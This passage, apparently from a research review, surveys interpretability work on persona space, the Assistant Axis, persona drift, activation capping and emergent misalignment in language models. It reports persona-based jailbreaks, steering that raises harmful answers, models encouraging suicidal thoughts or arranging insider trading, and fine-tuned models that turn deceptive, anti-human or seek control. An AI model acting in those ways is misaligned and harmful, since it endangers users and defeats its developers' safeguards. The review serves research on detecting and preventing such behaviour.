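Averaged over the models, the absolute cosine between the solver and verifier vectors is about 0.75, which gives a ratio of 1.28. For the interpreter and planner vectors, the cosine is about 0.18 and the ratio is 1.94. Ranks far below eight therefore show that the chosen vectors overlap. The researchers acknowledge that solving and checking may involve similar activity, or that the overlap may come from building all eight vectors with the same prompt template.

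Several processes could still underlie the curves, but the curves are hard to interpret. Because the vectors overlap, one change in activity moves several curves together: a shift of 1 along the solver vector changes the verifier curve by about 0.75. The summary curves are also averages over many answers, and as with the monkey recordings, an average over switches can look like a blend. Herrmann and colleagues counted how often the leading persona changed within a trace. But some persona always has the highest curve, so this count would show turn-taking even if all eight were active throughout.

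The paper's own checks give little support to the idea of eight distinct processes. A second language model labelled each paragraph of the traces with a persona. The curves matched these labels better than a fixed ranking by frequency in only two of the four models. The curves could predict whether an answer would be correct, but projections onto eight random directions did about as well. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the explorer curve was active although the text contained almost no exploring. The curve could reflect a hidden process, or the vector may respond to something besides exploration.

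A single process that changes its style as it works would explain most of these results. A person who reads a problem, tries some ideas, checks them and writes down an answer would produce similar curves. In the DeepSeek model, the best predictor of a wrong answer was a high monitor curve at the end, as one would expect if the solver hadn't finished. The experimenters capped sequences at 3,072 tokens, so some of these traces may have been cut off.

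The steering experiment doesn't show whether the personas compete either. Herrmann and colleagues strengthened or weakened the most predictive personas in particular paragraphs. Accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points in three models and fell by 14.5 points in Phi-4-reasoning. With 504 questions per model, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the smaller gains could be chance. The large drop shows that steering affected the computation. But to show competition, they would have had to weaken one persona and find that another became stronger. Even then, the competing personas would be ways of working towards the same correct answer.

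### Several voices in the text

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for multiple voices in what models write. They compared two models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with four conventional ones on 8,262 problems, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the traces. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than those of the conventional DeepSeek-V3 to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. Gemini also divided traces among speakers, identifying five in one chemistry problem, including a critical verifier, and seven in an attempt to rewrite a single sentence.

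To validate the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test doesn't show whether the judge would find several speakers in the notes of one person thinking aloud. The judge also assigned each word to a single speaker, so it could only represent the voices as taking turns.

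An intervention provides stronger evidence that the conversational style matters. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening it raised accuracy in an arithmetic game from 27.1% to 54.8%. The traces also contained more disagreement, checking and backtracking. Because changing one feature produced all these effects, they fit a single process that often interrupts itself at least as well as they fit a debate.

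Training experiments gave similar evidence. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers and proper formatting, it began to question and contradict itself more, though it wasn't rewarded for this. A copy first trained on written dialogues reached 38% accuracy after 40 steps of the same reward training, compared with 28% for a copy first trained on monologues. A conversation among voices can evidently be a good way to pursue one goal. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the traces are discussions within a simulated group or one mind simulating such a discussion.

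Herrmann's group found only weak agreement between the persona that a paragraph seemed to express and the one most active inside the model. The number of voices in the text is therefore unlikely to equal the number of internal processes. Researchers would have better evidence that a voice is a separate process if they could detect its influence while another voice was speaking.

### Controls for activity that the text drives

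The simplest control is shuffled text, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning. A pattern that survives shuffling probably comes from the vocabulary or from how the network processes any text. An untrained copy of the network shows which patterns the architecture alone produces. Comparing a chosen persona vector with random directions shows whether it carries any more information than they do. Artificial signals with the same smoothness would also have exposed the problem with the rotations in Llama.

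Researchers should also compare different goals on the same topic. If every example of a harmful goal concerns weapons and every example of a helpful one concerns recipes, a probe can tell the goals apart just by detecting weapons. Researchers should then check that the pattern for each goal holds across other topics.

The mouse experiments suggest a stricter test, since Richman and colleagues decoded the goal from neural activity before the odour arrived. Researchers could give a language model one of two instructions, followed by the same passage in either case, and compare its activity during the passage. The words of the passage could not explain any difference, but the model could still attend to the instruction, so the difference might only reflect a memory of its wording. To rule this out, researchers could word each goal in several ways, or convey it through examples without stating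 it, and test whether the same pattern appears.

Researchers could then push the activity from one pattern to the other and see what the model does afterwards. They would have to keep pushing over many tokens or change the saved keys and values, because a layer is designed to recover from a brief push.

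## Persona space and the Assistant Axis

The eight personas in the polylogue study came from a theory of how people solve problems. Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, and measured where the default assistant lies among them. If one direction in activation space accounts for most of the difference between characters, a single number might describe a model's character at any moment, and the model would look fairly unified.

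### Mapping 275 roles

Lu and colleagues drew up the roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4. The roles range from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. Each has five system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. The researchers combined each prompt with 240 questions designed to bring out differences in character, such as one about how the model views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. The models also answered the questions as themselves, with either a neutral system prompt or none.

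Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. Lu and colleagues dropped the last group, then averaged the residual stream at the middle layer over all tokens of the remaining responses. They averaged full and partial role-playing separately, which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors for each model.

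They subtracted the mean of these vectors from each one and ran PCA on the results. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Beckmann and Butlin take this to mean that persona space has enough dimensions to distinguish characters but few enough to study.

In all three models, the first component runs from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the trickster to sober professionals such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The default assistant is only 3% of the way in from the professional end. On the other leading components it is closer to the middle, 27% to 50% of the way in from the edge.

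To compare models, Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role's vector aligned with each component. For the first component, these loadings correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates collective characters, such as a swarm, from individual ones, such as a teenager, but Gemma's second component is noticeably different.

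However, all three models played the same roles, and PCA can only find variation that the list contains. Without roles such as ghost and leviathan, there would be less variance along the first component, and a list of politicians might have produced a different first component. The high correlation shows that the models organise these particular roles in the same way. A separate list of 240 traits gave a similar result, with calm and conscientious at one end and flippant and bitter at the other, but Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write that list too.

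The persona components also explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activity, depending on the model, across 18,777 replies from a dataset of ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

### How the axis is computed, and why base models matter

The Assistant Axis is the model's average activity when it answers as the default assistant, minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. Richman's group found the goal dimension in mice in much the same way. Any two sets of responses will differ somewhat on average, so the existence of such a direction means little. More interestingly, the axis lies close to the first principal component, which PCA found without any information about the default assistant.

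The cosine of the angle between two directions is a common measure of how close they are. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. At the middle layer, the cosine was above 0.71 in all three models, which means an angle of less than 45°. But in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, the default assistant did not lie at either end of the first component. Likeness to the assistant is a major difference between characters in these models, but not always the largest.

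A base model has only learned to continue text and has not yet been trained to be an assistant. If the axis appeared only after assistant training, that training might have built a new character. But if the base model already had the axis, the training probably selected a place among characters the model could already portray, as Marks and colleagues propose.

Lu and colleagues ran the assistant version's responses through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the assistant version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both versions processed identical text, and any model that can process the text would represent a ghost's lines differently from a consultant's.

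Steering is a better test because the base model has to write its own text. The researchers took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activity of the base versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more supportive and professional occupations, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. The speakers in these completions also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

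So the direction was already associated with helpful people before assistant training. Its link with being an AI seems to have come later. This supports the view that the assistant is one of many characters, but it does not show whether the mechanism that selects the character has goals of its own.

### Pushing a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues then steered the finished assistants as they played 50 roles close to the assistant, such as debugger and lawyer. A model would normally play these roles while still saying it is an AI. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". After they steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama was the most likely of the three models to take on a new identity, and Gemma tended to take on nonhuman ones.

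With stronger steering, the models often fell into mystical, poetic prose whatever the role. This style may be an artifact of the steering, like the overly spread-out predictions that Sarfati's group got when steering along a straight line, so it is not clear evidence of a hidden character beneath the assistant.

The researchers also steered models during persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something harmful by having it play a character who would. Without steering, between 65.3% and 88.5% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Without a character, the same questions got harmful responses 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the harmful responses. The models seldom refused outright, and usually redirected the answer towards something harmless. Steering away from the assistant made the jailbreaks slightly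 more successful.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can also leave its default character without any steering or jailbreak, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. To measure it, they had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The model's activity stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding, and mostly stayed there in those about writing. It moved well away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Users typically triggered the drift by disclosing something painful or pressing the model to reflect on its own workings.

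The content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the model's reply fairly well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. It hardly predicted the change from the model's previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message and less on the previous position. If so, a model's character is quite unlike a mouse's choice between food and water, which depended more on the mouse's previous choice than on its needs.

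However, the regression can't rule out a lasting state. Messages within a therapy or coding conversation resemble one another. If a model settled into one state at the start of each conversation and stayed there, the latest message would still predict its position well and the change in position poorly. Researchers could test this by sending the same message after different conversation histories.

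One case study suggests that the conversation history matters somewhat. A jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who arranged insider trading, and its activity moved away from the assistant. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the activity gradually moved back. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

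The finding that coding keeps models in character may hold only for short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long agentic coding sessions, in which a model works through a task in many small steps. One session had 9,643 steps. Several models drifted substantially, mainly in how they identified themselves and in their tone. Some began drifting almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed. Condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably reverse the drift, but inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual manner. Since a few lines of text could largely reverse a change that had lasted thousands of steps, the drift probably depends on what the text suggests about the speaker.

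Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the assistant leads to harmful answers. They started conversations with each of the 275 roles and ten unrelated questions, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The opening's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Among openings far from that end, the rate depended heavily on the role. For example, angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

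### Keeping activity within the normal range

If drift makes harm more likely, preventing it should help. Activation capping does this by setting a floor on the activity's position along the axis. Let h be the activity at a layer, v the axis scaled to length 1, h·v the position along it, and τ the floor. The new activity is

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Suppose the floor is 10. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 along the axis, raising the position to 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes, whereas ordinary steering would shift the position in both cases.

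Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions along the axis in 912,000 responses, which included role-playing and ordinary answers. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, although Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the study. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

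The researchers chose these settings after trying many on the same kinds of test, so the results may slightly overstate how well the cap works. Many jailbreaks still worked, since a 60% reduction would only lower an 80% success rate to 32%. The average position of ordinary assistant responses was close to the floor, so the cap must also alter many harmless answers, even if benchmark scores did not fall.

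When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages from the conversation in which Llama had encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognised the user's distress and suggested seeking support from other people. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. So a model can adopt a role's identity without adopting the role's willingness to do harm.

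### What a single axis says about unity

The best evidence for unity is that a push along one direction changes the name a model gives, its manner of speaking and its response to harmful requests together. If a separate process controlled each of these, there would be little reason to expect that. A model's position on the axis also partly predicts whether harmful answers will follow.

But this study could not have found a persistent goal state underlying every character. Before running PCA, Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the role vectors, which removes any activity the roles share. Subtracting the roles from the default assistant to get the axis removes it too. If the network had a goal that it pursued equally as the assistant, the pirate and the ghost, neither the components nor the axis would contain it. PCA had a similar limitation in the worm recordings.

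Averaging over each response also hides any switches within it, as averaging over trials did in the monkey recordings. Even at a single token, a position in the middle of the axis is ambiguous, as it was on the mice's goal dimension, because it could mean that both characters are strongly active or that neither is.

Prompted roles are also a poor substitute for goals. A model prompted to play a pirate may aim only to follow the prompt, in which case all 275 roles serve the same goal. A role may bring its own preferences, but the angel and demon roles have opposite aims and similar positions on the axis. The axis therefore measures how far a model is from its default and gives little indication of what the model is pursuing.

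Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards a default region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it". This is evidence against a single persistent character, though a deeper goal could stay the same while the character changes.

### The assistant inside other characters

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant within role-play. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment and some with a recognisable meaning. They had Gemma 3 4B answer emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They also had the model write stories about emotional characters.

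Features linked to the assistant stayed active when the model played a role. One feature, which makes the model comfort and validate the user, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all four characters. With one exception, the features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play character keeps a core of the assistant and adds to it, while a character in a story lacks this core.

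The type of message may explain part of this contrast, since every role-play message came from an emotional user, while the story requests gave the model nobody to comfort. This explanation works less well for a feature associated with being Gemma, a language model developed by Google. That feature was active in 11% to 67.7% of role-play samples, depending on the character, and in at most 2.2% of the stories.

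Another feature seems to separate speaking as a character from describing one. It was active in 4.3% of the assistant's samples, 45% of the teacher's and nearly all of those for the other three characters. When the researchers suppressed it, the model sounded like an assistant trying to portray someone. The feature sometimes activated without a role-play prompt, most often when a user expressed stress. The researchers describe it as part of an "Immersive Simulation Mode". In longer conversations, Gemma entered this mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

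Features of the assistant and the character were active in the same exchange, and weakening the character's features made the assistant more prominent. This is closer to simultaneous competition than anything in the role averages. But these features concern identity and style, which could both serve a single goal, such as giving the reply that the prompt calls for. Suppressing immersion might also switch off the role-play and leave the default behaviour, without any contest between the two.

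### More than one assistant direction

Other work suggests that a single direction does not capture all of the assistant's behavior. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared the Assistant Axis with the direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. The cosines were −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model, so they are nearly at right angles. This may be why steering towards the assistant made Lu's models redirect harmful requests more than refuse them.

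The axis also differs between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed it separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two independent estimates of the English axis had a cosine of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a cosine of 0.886. If English and Swahili shared one axis, noise of this size would reduce the cosine between their estimates to about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. The measured 0.378 is far lower, although nobody checked the machine translations of the prompts.

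Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has no single representation of the assistant across languages. A floor for capping that suits English would therefore alter the model's default activity in all 30 other languages. But the differences between the languages' axes had little effect on steering. In nine languages, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English one. The part that the axes share probably accounts for most of the steering effect.

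The straight line may be a simplification. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) mapped about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They estimate that the personas lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. They measured distance along this surface by moving between neighbouring personas instead of taking a straight line from one persona to another.

They then used distance to predict which of two personas would behave more like a third. Straight-line distance was right 60.8% to 62.1% of the time and distance along the surface 65.9% to 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the pairs where the two routes differed most, distance along the surface was more accurate by 11 to 12 percentage points. Human judges also found the characters halfway between two personas more natural when the steering followed the surface.

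So the shape matters, but even the better distance was wrong about a third of the time. These were also easy cases, since Xu and colleagues had picked one persona that behaved very much like the third and one that behaved very differently from it. Position in persona space evidently leaves out much of what determines behaviour. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the study gives each persona a single average vector, so a persona that acted differently in two contexts would still appear as one point.

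*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) represents a persona with several directions instead of one. Malik and ElSherief trained a classifier to detect a persona in a model's activity, removed the direction it relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. Scaling all the removed directions together usually changed behaviour more than scaling a single vector. For a persona that uses emoji in Llama 3 8B, it could lower the measured style by 54% or raise it by 71%, compared with 17% and 30% for a single vector. However, the single vector suppressed refusal more.

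Most of these personas, such as writing in capitals or answering in Chinese, are closer to habits than characters. The classifiers also used activity averaged over the whole prompt, including the instruction to adopt the persona, so some of the extra directions may reflect how the instruction was worded. In any case, finding several directions for one persona is not evidence of several agents.

Persona space seems to capture something that carries over between situations. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built one set of directions from deceptive and honest characters and another from sycophantic and critical ones. They then trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using only the activity's position along the top three components. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, these probes usually detected deception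 or sycophancy better than probes that used all the activity. They sometimes did worse on new examples from their training dataset, presumably because they could not use patterns specific to that dataset.

This suggests that related behaviours share a character-like state, though not necessarily the same one each time. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes worked well within each cluster but poorly across them. Three of the five datasets come from one benchmark, so the clusters may partly reflect how its questions were written. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters are distinct persona states or products of how they built the directions. If they are distinct states, each might have its own basin of attraction.

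## Emergent misalignment and whether characters are separate stable states

A model's characters might vary continuously, or the model might have a few separate states that it settles into. Jan Betley accidentally found the best-studied candidate for such a state, apart from the assistant, while training a model on insecure code for an unrelated experiment. Betley asked the model about its own alignment, and its answers described it as misaligned.

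### What training on insecure code did

Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 coding answers that all contained security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

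Beckmann and Butlin put the rate at 50% of the evaluation questions, compared with 0% for control models fine-tuned on secure code. Other experiments have found lower rates. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold used to exclude gibberish. Between 17% and 35% of answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, the rate was never above 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

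In another control, Betley's group presented the insecure code as educational in the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause it. The model seems to have generalised from what the code implied about someone who would write it unasked.

### Directions that control the behaviour

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after harmful fine-tuning and steered the original model with each. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of these responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening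 it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

Chen and colleagues (2025) started from traits instead and found a persona vector for each by the same kind of subtraction that gave the planner vector in the polylogue study. Their main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Beckmann and Butlin report that adding a vector induced the trait, subtracting it suppressed the trait, and shifts along the vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also keep a model from learning an unwanted trait by adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning, because the model then does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data. This suggests that the shift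 helps cause the change in character.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that two kinds of narrow training, on bad medical advice and on bad advice about extreme sports, led to highly correlated directions of misalignment. Steering worked best in a narrow band of middle layers and had almost no effect in late ones. Beckmann and Butlin infer that a persona vector acts as an early switch that selects among ways of responding the network already has. Training on insecure code could hardly have taught a model new political opinions or which dinner guests to choose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also supports an early origin, since the vectors changed most early in pretraining, long before anyone trained the model as an assistant.

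A single direction that changes so many behaviours suggests a fairly unified character, but there may be more than one. Several of Wang's other features concern sarcasm. One of these increased factual errors, while the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's mix of bad behaviours matched the effect of any one feature.

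Vetter and colleagues found similar variety. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than harmful training did. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with each of the three strongest features produced a different villainous character in response to the same prompt: one wanted the whole world to worship it, another laid down moral rules for men and women, and the third tried to mobilise the masses. Features picked at random from the same pool almost never caused coherent misalignment, so steering alone does not explain these results. The evil persona that researchers describe may be a family of related characters.

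### Simulated characters and a selected one

The older account of such findings is the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed in 2023. On this view, a pretrained model generates whatever character suits the text. It may produce a physician for one prompt and a Shakespearean villain for another, and none of these characters is the model itself.

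In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues keep this picture of pretraining and add that later training refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Under this model, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could explain emergent misalignment. Suppose the network starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning rather than malicious. A well-meaning assistant leaves a security flaw in 1% of its answers and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability of malice rises from 1% to 34% after one flawed answer and to 96% after two. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a lesson, both characters would have supplied it, so the odds would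 not have changed. Real training changes a model far more gradually, but Betley's controls showed this pattern.

Vetter and colleagues' work on training documents fits this account too. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. A villainous answer to a user is evidence about the Assistant in a way that a story about a villain is not. However, Vetter and colleagues point out that the phrasing of model-written text could also explain the difference.

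Marks and colleagues describe two observations that point in different directions on whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file and showed no sign of a goal that persists outside conversations. In the other test, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one. The message broke off before the result, and the model had to complete it. It wrote "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. This may be because the character influences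 what the model writes in other voices, or because the preferences belong to the network as a whole.

### What a basin would require

There is little point in counting characters if they are only passing simulations. Beckmann and Butlin argue that some are more than that. They propose that persona space has basins of attraction with natural boundaries, each corresponding to a coherent persona. Their three candidates are the assistant, the evil persona and "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe they have brought out in a chatbot.

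Like a dip in the ball's track, such a basin should be reachable from many starting points, resist small pushes and be hard to leave. All three tests require the track to keep its shape. Much of the evidence for an evil basin comes from fine-tuning, which changes the weights and, in this analogy, the shape of the track.

Beckmann and Butlin's main evidence here is Soligo's finding that different kinds of harmful training change a model in much the same direction. A model with no separate stable states could also change in the same direction each time.

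Experiments that change only the prompt are more relevant. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts that all fitted Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, phrased as the model's own earlier answers. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. As the number of facts rose, its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 on five unrelated questions, but only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. Similar lists about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. A prompt can apparently bring out a character only if the model has already learned that character well.

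The change was abrupt, which could mean that the activity crossed a ridge into another basin, or only that the evidence added up. The invented odds above jump from 1% to 96% in two steps without any basin, and Berczi and colleagues fitted their results with a model of this kind, in which evidence for a character adds up. The order of the evidence could help to separate the two explanations. If evidence only adds up, six facts about Hitler and six about being an AI should have the same effect in either order. If the first six facts put the model in a basin, it should tend to stay there when the other six are added.

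Berczi and Kim's group also regard characters induced by prompts as largely role-play, because the models often infer that the user wants a persona. The assistant may still be present underneath the character. Beckmann and Butlin cite a related finding that an assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, while a more deeply induced Voldemort does not.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that language models have basins of any kind, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They took the activation at one token, drew a circle through it in activation space, centred on the origin, and passed points all round the circle through several layers of the network. In some places neighbouring points ended up relatively close together, as they would in a basin. In others the layers spread them apart, which indicates a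 barrier. Activations from ordinary text lay in basins with barriers between them, while artificial activations with similar statistics generally lay in one shared basin.

Llama 3 8B Instruct had one basin for complying with requests and another for refusing them. As the model began to answer "Why is the sky blue?", the researchers pushed its activity into the refusal basin at the first token only. The model refused, and its activity tended to stay in that basin at later tokens. A basin should hold activity in this way, but the opening words of a refusal would also make the model likely to keep refusing.

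These basins describe what a few layers do to a single token, which is a much smaller scale than a persona. Even randomly chosen pairs of tokens from ordinary text had barriers between them, so a barrier between the assistant and a villain would mean little unless it was higher than the barriers between different words from the assistant.

Even the assistant character does not resist pressure very well. Beckmann and Butlin count it as sticky because models leave it only under conversational pressure, but that pressure can be slight. Users' painful disclosures were enough to draw the models that Lu and colleagues studied away from it. This suggests that the assistant character is at most a weakly stable state.

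There is better evidence that models return to the assistant character when nothing keeps them in another one. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 with a system prompt that made it "Paul". The experimenter stopped supplying this prompt after the first turn but kept the conversation history. After one automated check-in message, the agent treated Paul as somebody else in 8 of 10 sessions. This happened in none of 20 sessions when a rich conversation with a person replaced the check-in. Some agents later seemed to recover and chatted normally, but when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that still had the prompt. Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in 10 of 10 sessions.

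This looks like a return to a default state, but the model may have taken its identity from the agent software's own system prompt. That prompt was more than 27,000 characters long and stayed in place throughout.

Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi, Cozmin Ududec and colleagues as evidence that a model is hard to steer back once it has entered the evil region during a conversation. The group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then filled its prompt with contrary facts, such as that an AI has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. When the model had made two passes through the training data, the contrary facts recovered 68% of the lost alignment, but after five passes they recovered only 14%. More training made the character harder to dislodge with a prompt, but because the character came from fine-tuning, the result is little evidence of how hard it is to leave one that a conversation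 has brought out.

Further training can dislodge a harmful character quickly. After GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure code answers, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 secure ones, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code. Some other bad behaviours were still above their original level after longer retraining.

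Models often seem to leave a character easily within a conversation. A few ordinary questions brought Lu's insider-trading model back towards the assistant, and in *ContextEcho* one short inserted exchange largely undid the drift of a long coding session. But the earlier character can leave traces. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) told models that process both images and text to switch personality partway through a conversation. Models told to show low openness scored 1.0 on a personality questionnaire if that was their first personality and 2.3 if it followed another. If each personality were a separate basin, one would expect the second score to match either the old personality or the new one. A score in between looks more like a blend, unless it averages some answers from each.

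### Editing a character in the cache

Beckmann and Butlin tested how a character survives from one reply to the next. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had become a character called Aura, then shifted the keys and values in the KV cache by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. They did this in 16 of the middle layers, only at tokens the model had produced, and left the text of the conversation unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. A judge also rated how Aura-like the answers to 12 other questions were on a scale from 0 to 9, and the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 after the edit.

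The edit shows that the character depends on activity saved from earlier replies and that the visible text does not fully explain it. It does not show that Aura is a basin. The edit would also move a model that can shift gradually between Aura and the assistant, and "who are you?" invites one of two answers even if the underlying change is gradual. A series of increasingly large edits would be more informative. If Aura is a basin, the effects of small edits should fade over the next few replies, and edits beyond some size should make the model settle as the assistant.

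In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin kept the model close to the assistant while it was writing but did not intervene while it read the user's messages. Its position on the axis during those messages was almost the same as in a conversation with no intervention. The axis seems to represent the user at those times, so the model's own persona, unlike a mouse's goal, which stayed in place between trials, lapses while the user speaks. The model then rebuilds it for the next reply, partly from the cache.

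The assistant is therefore the most plausible basin of the three, though a shallow one. For Aura and the evil persona, the evidence shows that models can reach these characters and that particular directions control them. It is still unclear whether the two characters are separate states or regions of a continuum. Xu and colleagues steered models to natural-seeming characters halfway between two personas, which is some evidence for a continuum.

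### Fewer dimensions, less consistent characters

Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each version played 100 characters and, as each character, answered 30 questions about moral values ten times each on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code.

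The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measured repeatability as one divided by the typical spread of repeated answers. On average it fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code and by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code, so fine-tuning of either kind caused much of the drop. A general loss of ability does not explain the further drop after insecure code, because none of the four models did detectably worse on a general knowledge test after that training.

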